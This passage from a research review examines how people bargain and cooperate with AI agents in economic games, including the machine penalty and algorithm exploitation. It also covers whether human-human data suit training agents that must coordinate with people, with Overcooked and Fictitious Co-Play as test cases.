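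Proposers reacted more strongly, offering 4.81 to a person and 4.53 when ChatGPT would answer for that person, a drop of 6 per cent. The design may have enlarged both differences, because each participant stated one decision for a human partner and another for ChatGPT, and seeing the two questions together can lead people to answer them differently.

In another version of the experiment, participants did not know whether the other player had handed the decision to ChatGPT. They expected others to do so quite often, and players did so 41 per cent of the time. Yet across the five games, people behaved much as they did towards a human partner. People may therefore treat an agent they cannot identify as a machine roughly as people treat each other in its human-human training data, and change their behaviour only when they know for certain that it is a machine. Rules that require machines to identify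 themselves would then make human-machine data more valuable.

### Alternating offers against a language model

In the ultimatum game, bargaining ends after one offer. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, studied a longer negotiation at the University of Osaka. Two players divide 100 points in at most three stages. The first player makes an offer, and if the second player refuses it, they make a counteroffer. If the first player refuses the counteroffer, they make a final offer, and if the second player refuses that, both get nothing. Each further stage multiplies the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

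Working backwards gives the division that two purely selfish players would reach. In the third stage, the second player would accept next to nothing, so the first player could take all 100 points, worth 100 × 0.6² = 36 after two delays. In the second stage, the second player must therefore offer the first player 60, because 60 × 0.6 = 36. That leaves 40 for the second player, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16 after one delay. The first player can end the game at once by offering 16.

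The 78 participants, mostly students, played ten rounds each. A third played against each other, and the rest knowingly played against an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agent remembered earlier stages of the same round but not earlier rounds. Half of those who faced the agent played under a rule that let a person benefit from its points. Under this rule, there was a 50 per cent chance that a participant's pay would depend on what an AI agent in the same role had won from somebody else.

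| | Person against person | Person against AI | Person against AI with a human beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer made by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among 130 opening offers by people | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| People's acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| First player's share of the points earned, in rounds where that player was a person | 57.5% | 62.4% | 61.5% |
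| Rounds that ended without a deal | 11 of 130 | 5 of 260 | 0 of 260 |

People offered less to the agent than to each other, and the difference held when the researchers controlled for the round and personal characteristics. But hardly anyone offered as little as 16, so people did not treat the agent as a purely self-interested player. Human first players also got a larger share of the points when they faced the agent.

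Responders showed no such gap, accepting unfair offers (those below 50) about equally often from the agent and from a person. In the last five rounds, they were more likely to accept an unfair offer from the agent. Fu and colleagues suggest that participants gradually came to see other people's low offers as deliberate. In questionnaires after the game, those who had bargained with the agent reported less anger and disappointment, which fits this account. Borthakur and colleagues found the reverse, and the two games differ in too many ways to show why.

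In the version without a beneficiary, all 18 refusals of the agent's opening offers were followed by counteroffers that would have given the person fewer points than the offer they had refused, so these people were not simply holding out for more. The same happened in 11 of the 15 cases where people refused another person's opening offer.

The agent opened with exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds, close to what people offered each other and far above 16. With this human-like opening, it did about as well as a human proposer at getting low offers accepted. People might also have accepted 30, but we can't tell from the records because the agent almost never offered it. An agent trained on these encounters would have the same gap in its knowledge as the overgenerous proposer in the earlier bargaining example.

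The experiment was small, with 26 people in each version. Some of the statistical tests, including the one for the rise in acceptance to 97.6 per cent, treat repeated decisions by the same person as if they came from different people. This makes the results look more certain than they are, since a few stubborn participants could account for many of the refusals.

Fu and colleagues also review studies of less abstract negotiations. In Chen and Huang (2026), human retailers bargained with language models over the price and quantity of goods. Most results resembled those between people, but the models secured higher prices when the retailers carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. In Shen and Jin (2024), people who imagined haggling as consumers moved their counteroffers less when the seller was an algorithm, because they thought its price was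 better informed. If so, a machine's first offer carries information that the same offer from a person would not, and data on bargaining between people do not show this.

### When a person receives the machine's earnings

Machines that bargain commercially do so on someone's behalf. Fu and colleagues mention the chatbots that Walmart uses to negotiate with its suppliers. Their experiment suggests that people are much less likely to refuse a machine's low opening offer when the machine is bargaining for a human, with refusals falling from 18 in 129 to 3 in 126. Having a human beneficiary made almost no difference to what people offered the machine.

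The payment rule makes the drop in refusals more striking. With a beneficiary, a participant's own result counted towards their pay only half the time, so turning down 40 points cost them half as much on average as before. This should have led to more refusals if people cared only about their own money and punishing unfairness. They refused less often, presumably because a refusal could now take money from another participant. Offering the agent more also cost participants less on average, yet offers did not rise.

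The researchers explain the unequal effect by saying that the first player has a strong position in this game and is reluctant to give it up. The participants' answers suggest a simpler reason. Most understood the payment rule, but many said it had little effect on their decisions. A responder who refuses an offer leaves the other side with nothing, and so may be more likely to think of the person behind the machine than a proposer who offers a few points less.

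Ozkes and colleagues also found that people gave up more money when an algorithm's earnings went to a person. But in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, ChatGPT always acted for a real participant, and proposers still offered less when ChatGPT made the decision. A human beneficiary therefore does not make people treat a machine as well as they treat each other directly. The beneficiary in all these experiments was another participant, and a supplier may feel less concern for the shareholders of a large company.

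### Whether people hold machines to different norms

The shift may occur because people have different ideas of what a machine ought to do. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested this with 2,658 people in Britain and the United States. Participants rated how socially appropriate various decisions were, and earned a bonus if their answer matched the most common one in their group. This gave them a reason to report what they thought others considered appropriate rather than their personal taste.

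The first of the two experiments used the dictator game, in which one player divides ten pounds and the other has no say. One group of participants rated how appropriate each division was when a person made it. A second group rated the same divisions when a person had delegated the choice to a language model. Both groups rated an even split as the most appropriate, but the second group gave lower ratings to eight of the eleven possible divisions, including every one that favoured the person the model acted for.

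On a scale from −1 to 1, the largest gap was about 0.2, for giving away four pounds. The gap for an even split was almost as large. Since an even split cheats nobody, people seem to object partly to the delegation itself. A model trained on human-human data would still propose the right division, but people might approve of it less.

In the second experiment, participants judged how appropriate it is to refuse an offer in an ultimatum game. They considered it more appropriate to refuse a generous offer, of six dollars or more out of ten, when it came from a language model rather than a person. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people think a model should not give away too much of the money of the person it represents. Participants did not consider it more appropriate to refuse a low offer from a model, and they had no objection to a model refusing low offers on someone's behalf.

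These ratings do not explain why people in some experiments refuse more low offers from machines, and for generous offers they conflict with the behaviour that Borthakur and colleagues observed. People may think it proper to refuse a machine's foolish offer of eight dollars but take the money anyway. A developer can learn from such ratings which offers will offend, but still needs records of what people accept.

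### People who know they are training a machine

Training an AI separately for interaction with people requires records of people dealing with machines, and those people will often know what the records are for. In Treiman and colleagues' first experiment, participants responded to 24 offers of one to six dollars out of ten. Half of the offers were labeled as coming from an AI and half as coming from a person. The researchers told about half of the participants that their answers would train an AI that they would face in a later session. These participants rejected more of the unfair offers, those of three dollars or less, than the others did.

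Self-interest could explain this, because a fairer AI would pay participants more later. The second experiment therefore added a group whose answers would train an AI that only other people would meet. This group refused unfair offers as often as those training an AI for themselves, and both groups refused them more often than people who had heard nothing about training. This time, both groups also refused more offers of four dollars.

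Participants received 5 per cent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so refusing three dollars on principle risked at most 15 cents. The training groups, unlike the others, also saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder, so some of the effect may come from feeling watched.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tested the motive in another way in the experiments reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*. Some participants trained an AI responder that would later receive their own proposals. By accepting low offers, they could have earned more immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. They still refused unfair offers, which suggests that they followed a habit or norm of fairness rather than working out what would pay best.

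Across five experiments in Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, people again changed their behaviour to teach an AI fairness. Those who had trained an AI kept up the new behaviour when they played again later, even though they knew their answers would no longer train anything. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), a report from WashU, the researchers' university, Kool said that people may not have felt a strong obligation to make AI more ethical.

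In the 2023 experiments, people refused offers from an AI as often as offers from a person, but knowing that they were training an AI affected how often they refused. A developer who replaces human-human data with human-machine data from people who know they are training an AI may therefore remove a small error and introduce a larger one.

The new error would make a proposer too generous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in ordinary use 85 per cent of people accept three dollars out of ten from a machine and 95 per cent accept four. The machine then earns an average of 7 × 0.85 = 5.95 dollars by offering three and 6 × 0.95 = 5.70 by offering four. If only 75 per cent accept three dollars when they know they are training the machine, that offer appears to earn 5.25, and the machine learns to offer four. As in the earlier example of an overgenerous proposer, a high acceptance rate would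 hide the mistake.

People who teach an AI fairness may be telling its developer how they want it to behave, and a company might reasonably prefer the four-dollar offer for that reason. In that case, the data record what people want from the machine, and the company should not use the data to predict what people will accept.

A developer can estimate the size of the error by collecting some records from a randomly chosen group of people who are told, truthfully, that their choices will not be used for training. The group should include only people who have never knowingly trained such a system, because the change in behaviour persists after training.

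### Direction and size of the shift

The most consistent change is that people offer less to a machine they have identified than to a person. The difference was 6 per cent in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues and 8 per cent in the one by Fu and colleagues, though Ozkes and colleagues found little difference. The lower offers resemble the machine penalty in cooperation games.

People's demands of a machine vary more. The minimum offer they would accept rose by about 6 per cent when they learned that a human proposer had an aid, and by 1 per cent when ChatGPT made the offer. Demands tend to rise when people consider the machine an unfair advantage or believe they are training it, and people who can choose may avoid it altogether. They are more willing to accept a low offer when refusing would cost another person money. In the Osaka experiment, they also became more willing after several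 rounds.

Shifts of this size do not always change what a machine should do. In the Osaka game, a machine playing second receives an opening offer of about 38 points instead of the 42 predicted from human-human data. If it refuses, its points in the next stage count for only 0.4 of their face value, so it would need more than 95 of the 100 points to come out ahead. It should therefore accept 38, just as it should accept 42. The machine earns about 4 points less because people offer it less, and retraining it to answer opening offers would not recover those points.

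## Laboratory games of cooperation and trust with machines

In games where one player can profit from another's cooperation, people cooperate less with a partner they believe is a machine than with one they believe is human. Researchers call this gap the machine penalty, and it can be much wider than the difference in how people treat machines and humans in bargaining.

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to let them down and want to protect themselves, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to take advantage of that. The motive matters to a developer because a machine can overcome distrust by cooperating reliably, but this also makes it easier to exploit.

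### Exploitation in one-off games

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments with 1,975 participants, designed to tell these motives apart. Participants played a single game with an anonymous person or an AI. The AI's choices imitated those of people in the same game, so the two kinds of partner behaved alike.

In the Trust game, the first player can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then share, which gives each of them 70, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, players get 70 each if both cooperate and 30 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the other player gets nothing. Chicken is similar, but two defectors get nothing and a player who cooperates alone gets 20. In the Stag Hunt, two cooperators get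 100 each, a defector always gets 50, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing.

| Game | Choices observed | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 201 | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 150 | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 201 | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
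| Chicken | 204 | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 205 | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The widest gap was among second players in the Trust game, who shared much less often with the AI than with a person. They already knew that their partner had trusted them, so fear of betrayal cannot explain the difference. First players, who did have to rely on their partner, trusted the AI as often as they trusted a person. Karpus and colleagues call this readiness to take advantage of a cooperative machine "algorithm exploitation".

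Results from the Stag Hunt also help show whether people want to beat a machine. A player who defects against a cooperator finishes ahead by 50 points to 0, but earns 50 points less than by cooperating. Participants cooperated with the AI nearly as often as with people, so most apparently wanted to earn more money rather than beat the machine.

The evidence is weaker for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. The researchers used one-sided tests because they had predicted the direction of the effect, and both drops would fall just short of statistical significance in two-sided tests. The gap in the Trust game is far too large to be due to chance. It also persisted in follow-up experiments that described the AI differently, including one in which the AI earned money for an institution. Exploitation was weaker in the follow-ups with Chicken.

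The last experiment, with 326 people, tested how participants respond to kindness. Participants reached the final stage only after their partner had taken a risk for their benefit with nothing extra to gain. They could then split the winnings equally or take everything. Of 49 people whose partner was human, 43 per cent split the winnings, compared with 22 per cent of 51 people with an AI partner. Those who took everything felt much less guilty if they had taken it from an AI.

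The shift in the Trust game is large enough to change what a machine should do. A first player who stops gets 30 points. One who trusts gets 70 if the second player shares and nothing otherwise, so trusting yields more on average if more than about 43 per cent of second players share. In the human-human data 75 per cent share, which makes trusting worth about 53 points on average, so an agent trained on those data would trust. With people who know that it is a machine, it would average about 24 points, less than it would get by stopping.

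Retraining on human-machine data would correct this mistake but leave people much worse off. The retrained agent would never trust anyone. It would gain about 6 points a game, while the average for second players would fall from 90 points to 30. Karpus and colleagues warn that machines that learn from their own dealings with people may become less cooperative too.

A point was worth 2 cents, so a second player who took everything gained only 60 cents more than one who shared. With stakes this small, the experiments cannot show how often people would share larger sums with either kind of partner.

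### A smaller gap in Japan

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. Second players in the Trust game shared with an AI 56 per cent of the time and with a person 66 per cent of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated with an AI and with a person at almost the same rate, 42 and 41 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people in Japan would exploit the AI too, but these results did not bear that out.

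The researchers' claim that exploitation is absent in Japan is stronger than their data allow. When they combined the choices that best reveal exploitation in the two games, cooperation in Japan was 61 per cent with an AI and 69 per cent with a person. This gap could be due to chance, or people in Japan could really be somewhat less cooperative with AI. There is stronger evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States (p = 0.008).

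People in Japan who had exploited an AI also reported more guilt than those in the United States, with average ratings of 2.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

In Japan, the share of second players who returned the AI's trust was above the 43 per cent at which trusting becomes worthwhile. An agent trained on human-human data would therefore be right to trust people in Japan but wrong to trust them in the United States. Pooling human-machine data from both countries could obscure this difference, so for this game a developer would need to train on data from the country where the machine will operate.

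### What disclosure costs in repeated play

In one-off games, a machine cannot punish people who exploit it. *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 698 people each played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. The partner was either another participant or S++, a program that learns during play which of several strategies works best. S++ rewards cooperation, forgives some lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

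The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and misled the others:

| Actual partner | Told it was a person | Told it was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 170 participants | 180 participants |
| Bot | 160 participants | 188 participants |

People cooperated slightly more with the bot than with other people, in 46 per cent of rounds compared with 41 per cent. This was mainly because cooperation between people declined over time while the bot kept it steady. But participants cooperated less when they believed their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. Disclosing that the partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about 10 percentage points, which more than cancelled the bot's advantage over human partners.

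Experience did not remove the penalty. There was no significant gap in the first round, but one appeared in the second and lasted for the rest of the game. The researchers also told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human, but this made essentially no difference.

The bot's own learning may account for part of the 10 points. S++ keeps an "aspiration level", its expected payoff per round. This level starts at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. When people defect, it falls, and the bot becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. The level fell further when people knew they were playing a bot, and stayed much higher in simulated games between two copies of S++. The bot thus adapted separately to each kind of partner, as the 2024 proposal recommends.

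### Measuring the penalty without a machine

In a repeated game with a real machine, each player reacts to the other, so the effect of people's beliefs is mixed with the effect of the machine's behaviour. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, separated these effects by using only human players. They put nearly 2,000 people into groups of four and told the members of some groups that the other three were machines.

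The groups played 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, players decided how many of their tokens to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the four players, so each token contributed returned 0.4 to everyone, including the contributor. Contributing a token therefore cost the player 0.6 but earned the group 1.6.

When players saw only the group's result, those who believed that their partners were machines contributed less, by 2.4 to 4.0 tokens a round (95 per cent confidence interval). The gap remained when players could see each other's contributions, when they could pay to reward each other, and when they could pay to punish each other. It was no longer detectable when they could both reward and punish.

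Makovi and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. When only rewards were available, people who had just received two or three rewards from supposed machines often contributed less in the next round, as if testing whether the rewards would continue. The possibility of punishment seems to have discouraged this, although players hardly ever punished anyone.

Part of the narrowing may have come from people treating each other worse. Compared with having only one of the two tools, having both raised contributions to supposed machines by 1.8 tokens and lowered contributions to known humans by 1.0. The decrease could be due to chance, but if it is real, it accounts for more than a third of the narrowing.

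The penalty also depended on how many machines people thought were in the group. Players who believed that only one or two of the others were machines contributed as much as players who believed everyone was human. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) likewise reports that, when players see only anonymous group totals, how much they cooperate depends on the group's behaviour, not on whether its members are labelled human or machine. Data from games between humans may therefore be good enough for training a machine that joins a mostly human group.

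Other researchers vary the label on the same machine. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), people played a prisoner's dilemma against language models presented as a person, a rule-based program or a language model. This method works only if people believe the labels. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), which showed each participant a rapid series of partners labelled as people or bots, acknowledges that participants may have guessed that the "people" were not real. Such doubts would make the measured penalty for being labelled a bot too small.

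### ChatGPT deciding for another person

Besides the ultimatum game, the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, published in PNAS Nexus, included four games that test trust, cooperation and coordination. In all of them, people treated ChatGPT less favourably than they treated another person.

| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner | 74% | 62% |
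| Returned to a partner who had trusted them, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Chose the most popular answer in a matching game | 69% | 60% |

In the matching game, both players earn more if they independently pick the same word from a list of five.

Distrust plays a larger part here than in the experiments by Karpus and colleagues. Participants rated the AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people, and fewer of them trusted it with their money. They also cooperated with it less in the Stag Hunt, where exploiting a cooperative partner earns less than cooperating. They were wrong to doubt it in the Stag Hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, because ChatGPT always cooperated in both.

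Exploitation was much milder than in the American Trust game. People returned 8 per cent less when ChatGPT had trusted them than when a person had, whereas in the American game the share of people who returned trust was less than half as large with an AI as with a person. The human beneficiary may explain the difference, although the amounts, instructions and participants also differed. Senders who trusted gave up 2 units and got back 2.35 on average, so an agent trained on human-human data would still be right to trust.

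In *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, an article for the news site PsyPost, Petrova (2026) wrote that these reactions led to "worse outcomes for everyone involved". Dvorak and colleagues calculated more mixed payoffs. Compared with games between people only, average payoffs rose in the prisoner's dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the ultimatum game because ChatGPT was more cooperative and generous than people. They fell in the matching game, where it rarely picked the popular answer. In the Trust game, ChatGPT often trusted others but returned little, which favoured the receiver. People's reactions reduced the benefits of ChatGPT's generosity but did not always cancel them.

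These reactions disappeared when ChatGPT's role was hidden. Players handed over 41 per cent of their decisions when they could do so secretly, compared with 38 per cent when they could not. Secret use would have been difficult to detect. A separate group of 647 people could not reliably identify ChatGPT's decisions in four of the five games unless they also read its written reasons.

### A mismatch that attitudes do not explain

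People and machines can also fail to cooperate because they play differently. Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, using a game in which two players take turns picking blocks worth different amounts of money. They can earn the most by alternating who gets the best set each round, but whoever gives it up first has to trust the other player to do the same later. A less profitable but safer arrangement gives both players a fair amount in every round.

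Forty people played 15 rounds in pairs, and half of the pairs could talk. None of the ten pairs that could not talk took turns getting the best set, and most settled on the safer arrangement. Pairs of bots running a relative of the S++ program often learned to take turns even without communicating. Pairs made up of a person and a robot running the same program frequently failed to cooperate when they could not communicate.

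The program did well with copies of itself and badly with people because its learning method took too little account of how people deal with risk. It tries high-earning strategies first and safer ones only after these fail, whereas people who have no way to talk prefer to avoid the risk. Cooperation can therefore break down even if people treat the program as they treat each other. Data from games between people would have been useful because they show which arrangement people expect.

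### What the pooled studies show

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 162 studies that compared people's responses to a human partner and to a machine that performed equally well. Its meta-analysis combines 468 results from 146 of these studies and reports each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. For a choice that about half of people make, a g of 0.1 corresponds to about 5 percentage points.

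| Response to a machine compared with a person | Pooled difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Helping or benefiting the partner | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Moral engagement, including guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Performance on a task | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |

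People were thus as willing to rely on a machine as on a person, but less willing to do something for its benefit. This is closer to the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found than to the distrust that people showed toward ChatGPT. The near-zero result for strategic choices suggests that the penalty is small in a typical economic game, but this category combines different games and roles, and an average can hide a large gap in one of them. In the American Trust game, for instance, the gap appeared only among second players.

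People rated machines as less likeable and less competent than humans overall, but there was no significant difference when the machine and the human partner looked alike. People who only imagined the encounter rated machines much lower on qualities such as rapport and empathy (g = −0.71), while those who took part in one rated them about the same as humans (g = 0.08). Developers should therefore be wary of training a machine on people's answers to hypothetical questions about it.

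Most of the studies covered a single encounter, and none of those in the review used generative AI. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a more recent review, concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

### Conversation and experience

The penalty may shrink as people get to know machines that can talk, but familiarity alone does not seem enough. Nearly half of the participants in the study by Dvorak and colleagues had used ChatGPT before, and they reacted to it no more favourably than the rest. Experience with a particular machine's behaviour may matter more. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can come to favour AI partners that prove trustworthy.

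Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, studied 1,152 people and found that language models overcame the machine penalty to cooperation when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. If people exploit unconditional kindness, training a machine simply to be as cooperative as possible may make the problem worse.

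Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, tested how conversation affects cooperation. Their 234 participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with an 80 per cent chance after each round that the game would continue. Those who knowingly played with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds when they could not chat with it. One chat before each game raised this to 84 per cent, and a chat before every round raised it to 85 per cent. With a chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more often with the AI than with another person, although the gap faded in the last three games.

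The results show that a machine penalty is not inevitable, but not that conversation removed one. The researchers had no pairs of people who played without chatting, so there may have been no penalty to remove. They also ran the games in which people chatted with the AI in Lancaster, and the human pairs and the games without chat in Birmingham. People had up to 120 seconds for each chat with the AI but 40 seconds with another person. These differences are unlikely to explain a rise of 35 points, but they could explain a gap of 8 points.

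People also seemed to follow different strategies with the AI than with a person. With a chat before every round, an estimated 40 per cent of those playing with a person used tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. Against the AI, the estimate was close to zero, and 40 per cent appeared to cooperate whatever it did, compared with 15 per cent against a person. Anwar and Georgalos caution that the two strategies are hard to tell apart here. The AI rarely defected first, and a tit-for-tat player never defects against a partner that always cooperates.

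A developer who trained an agent on these records would face the same uncertainty. Mutual cooperation earns each player 30 points a round, but defecting against a cooperator earns 37. If people really cooperate with the AI unconditionally, an agent rewarded only for its own points would learn to exploit them, whereas human-human data, in which more people retaliate, would have taught it that defecting lowers its score. If people only appear to cooperate unconditionally because the AI gave them no reason to retaliate, an agent that started to defect would lose their cooperation.

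## Training experiments that vary the partner an agent learns from

Training experiments come closest to the direct test described earlier because they change the partner an agent learns with. Most use games in which both players receive the same score. Nobody can gain by exploiting the machine, so the experiments measure coordination and leave out most of the motives behind the machine penalty.

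### Bots that copy human play

In *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game* (2021), Takko, Bhattacharya and colleagues tested bots that imitate people. Thirty volunteers at Aalto University in Finland, in three teams of ten, played a game on a network of 30 positions. Players swapped places with neighbours from other teams to gather their own team into one connected cluster. They could see only their immediate neighbours and the size of each team's largest cluster.

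A team earned 5 points when its cluster reached six players and 7 more when it reached nine. It also earned 4 points for each of the other teams that reached nine, so the maximum was 20. A game lasted at most 15 rounds.

The bots followed a fixed rule that the researchers had fitted to an earlier experiment with only human participants. For each possible swap, the rule used the sizes of nearby clusters to estimate how likely a person was to request or accept it.

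| Players | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 people | 4 | All 20 points in every game |
| Three teams of 5 people and 5 bots | 5 | Lowest average score |
| One team of people, one of bots and one mixed | 4 | Slightly better than three mixed teams |
| 30 bots | 100 simulated | Better than both mixed groups, but below 20 on average |

Takko and colleagues had expected the bots to speed up the game by moving more. The mixed groups made more requests, about 90 per game compared with 61 in the all-human and all-bot groups, but the bots' requests often broke up clusters that were already earning points. The researchers suggest that the bots, unlike people, could not process information or adapt well.

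They also mention a simpler cause. Everyone in the earlier experiment had shared the goal of completing all three clusters, so the bots kept pursuing full clusters of ten in a game that rewarded clusters of six and nine. Takko and colleagues had trained other agents on the new scoring, but used them only to decide how many rounds to play. Testing those agents in the mixed groups would have shown how much of the loss came from the outdated goal.

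The experiment is therefore weak evidence for separate training. The participants did not know that bots had joined, so their attitude to machines cannot explain the result, and the 13 games all drew on the same 30 people. *A new sociology of humans and machines* contrasts these bots with much simpler ones that occasionally make a random move. At well-connected points in a network, the simpler bots helped groups of people coordinate faster, even when people knew about them, so a machine evidently does not have to behave like a person to be a good partner for people.

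### Overcooked and the human proxy

The most common test of coordination with people is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked that Carroll and colleagues introduced in 2019. Two players share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it, which earns both players 20 points. At each step a player can move in one of four directions, stay still, or use whatever is in front of them.

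The five kitchens pose different problems. In Cramped Room, the players easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player is closer to some of the equipment. In Coordination Ring, they block each other unless they circle in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, neither can make soup alone. In Counter Circuit, it is faster to pass onions across a counter than to carry them around it.

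The researchers recorded 12 to 17 usable games of people playing with each other in each kitchen and divided them in half. They used behaviour cloning to fit a model of a human player to each half. One model served as a training partner, and the other was the human proxy used for testing.

They then trained three kinds of agent by reinforcement learning. The first trained in self-play, the second in a population of three agents that all learned together, and the third with the cloned human player. In most kitchens, the third kind began in self-play and switched gradually to the clone. Without the initial self-play, it tended to let the clone do all the cooking.

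The self-play agents scored far lower with the human proxy than with copies of themselves, and they struggled to match a plain clone of human play. The agent trained with a clone did much better, coming closer to the estimated best possible score, which was set by an agent trained with the proxy itself.

Sixty people recruited online then each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The clone-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. Its overall lead over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01) was statistically significant.

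In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots and waited for a person to empty it while the person was filling the other. In Coordination Ring, they kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with people until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent used both pots and often adapted to the direction a person chose.

Human-human data helped a machine work with people, even though the people knew it was a machine. In a game with a shared score, how people played with each other was a much better guide than how self-play agents played. This supports the proposal's claim that agents need different training for people and for machines, but not its claim that human-human data are unsuitable for training agents to work with people.

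### What people did when they knew

The same experiment also shows that human-human data can leave out some of the ways people behave with an AI. Many participants did not try to cook, and instead watched the agent or got in its way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that they were looking for its breaking point, because the instructions had told them they would play with an AI.

The researchers removed 41 games before the main analysis. Some were incomplete or had an inactive player, and the rest involved uncooperative play. When the games with uncooperative play were included, the clone-trained agent's lead over the self-play agent fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The analysis that includes these games is more relevant to a company whose customers may also test its product by being uncooperative.

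In Cramped Room, the self-play agents always took the same route to deliver soup, even if someone was standing in the way. Some people learned to keep clear of that route, which raised the agents' scores. The human proxy could not learn, and this may be why the clone-trained agent's lead was smaller with people than with the proxy.

Carroll and colleagues also tested a planning program that calculated its moves from a model of its partner. It did well with an exact model of the test partner. When it instead used an inaccurate model, the clone trained on the other half of the data, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game, partly because the researchers had removed all randomness from both players to make planning feasible.

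Another possible explanation for the clone-trained agent's success is that a clone behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with it encounters more situations. If so, the clone does not need to resemble a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but acknowledged that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

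### A varied population and no human data

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues tested that possibility with a two-stage method called Fictitious Co-Play.

In the first stage, the researchers trained 32 agents separately in self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end of training. This gave 96 partners that ranged from unskilled to expert.

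In the second stage, a new agent trained with partners drawn at random from this collection. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them. If ρ₁ to ρ₉₆ are their policies, the agent looks for the policy π that maximises the average return

(1/96) · Σᵢ J(π, ρᵢ).

The researchers compared the Fictitious Co-Play agent with agents trained in self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a clone of human players. In their trial, 114 people in the United States each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of these agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent served more soup than teams with any of the others (p < 0.001 for each). People preferred it to the clone-trained agent, but the difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). The clone-trained agent again did better than the self-play agent.

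When Strouse and colleagues removed the half-trained and untrained partners from training, the average number of soups served with a human proxy fell from 10.6 to 4.7, and the average with a partner that acted at random fell from 8.6 to 1.0. People in the trial stood still much of the time, as untrained agents often do and expert agents rarely do. The size of the training population mattered less. Reducing it from 32 agents to 4 lowered the average with the proxy to 8.4, and increasing it to 128 raised the average to 10.8.

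The new agent even did better with the human proxy than the clone-trained agent did, although the clone-trained agent had trained with a very similar model. This suggests that training with a wide range of partners is more useful than training with a narrow imitation of people. However, the clone was a weak baseline, because Strouse and colleagues had only five recorded games per kitchen and used half of them for testing. Carroll and colleagues had about three times as many.

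A varied population can still lack behaviour that is common among people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen in which players can make onion or tomato soup, but tomato soup takes many extra moves. Agents trained to maximise the score all make onion soup, whatever their skill level. A person who dislikes onions may use only tomatoes, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent disrupts that person's plan. To prevent this, the population must include partners with preferences that lower the score.

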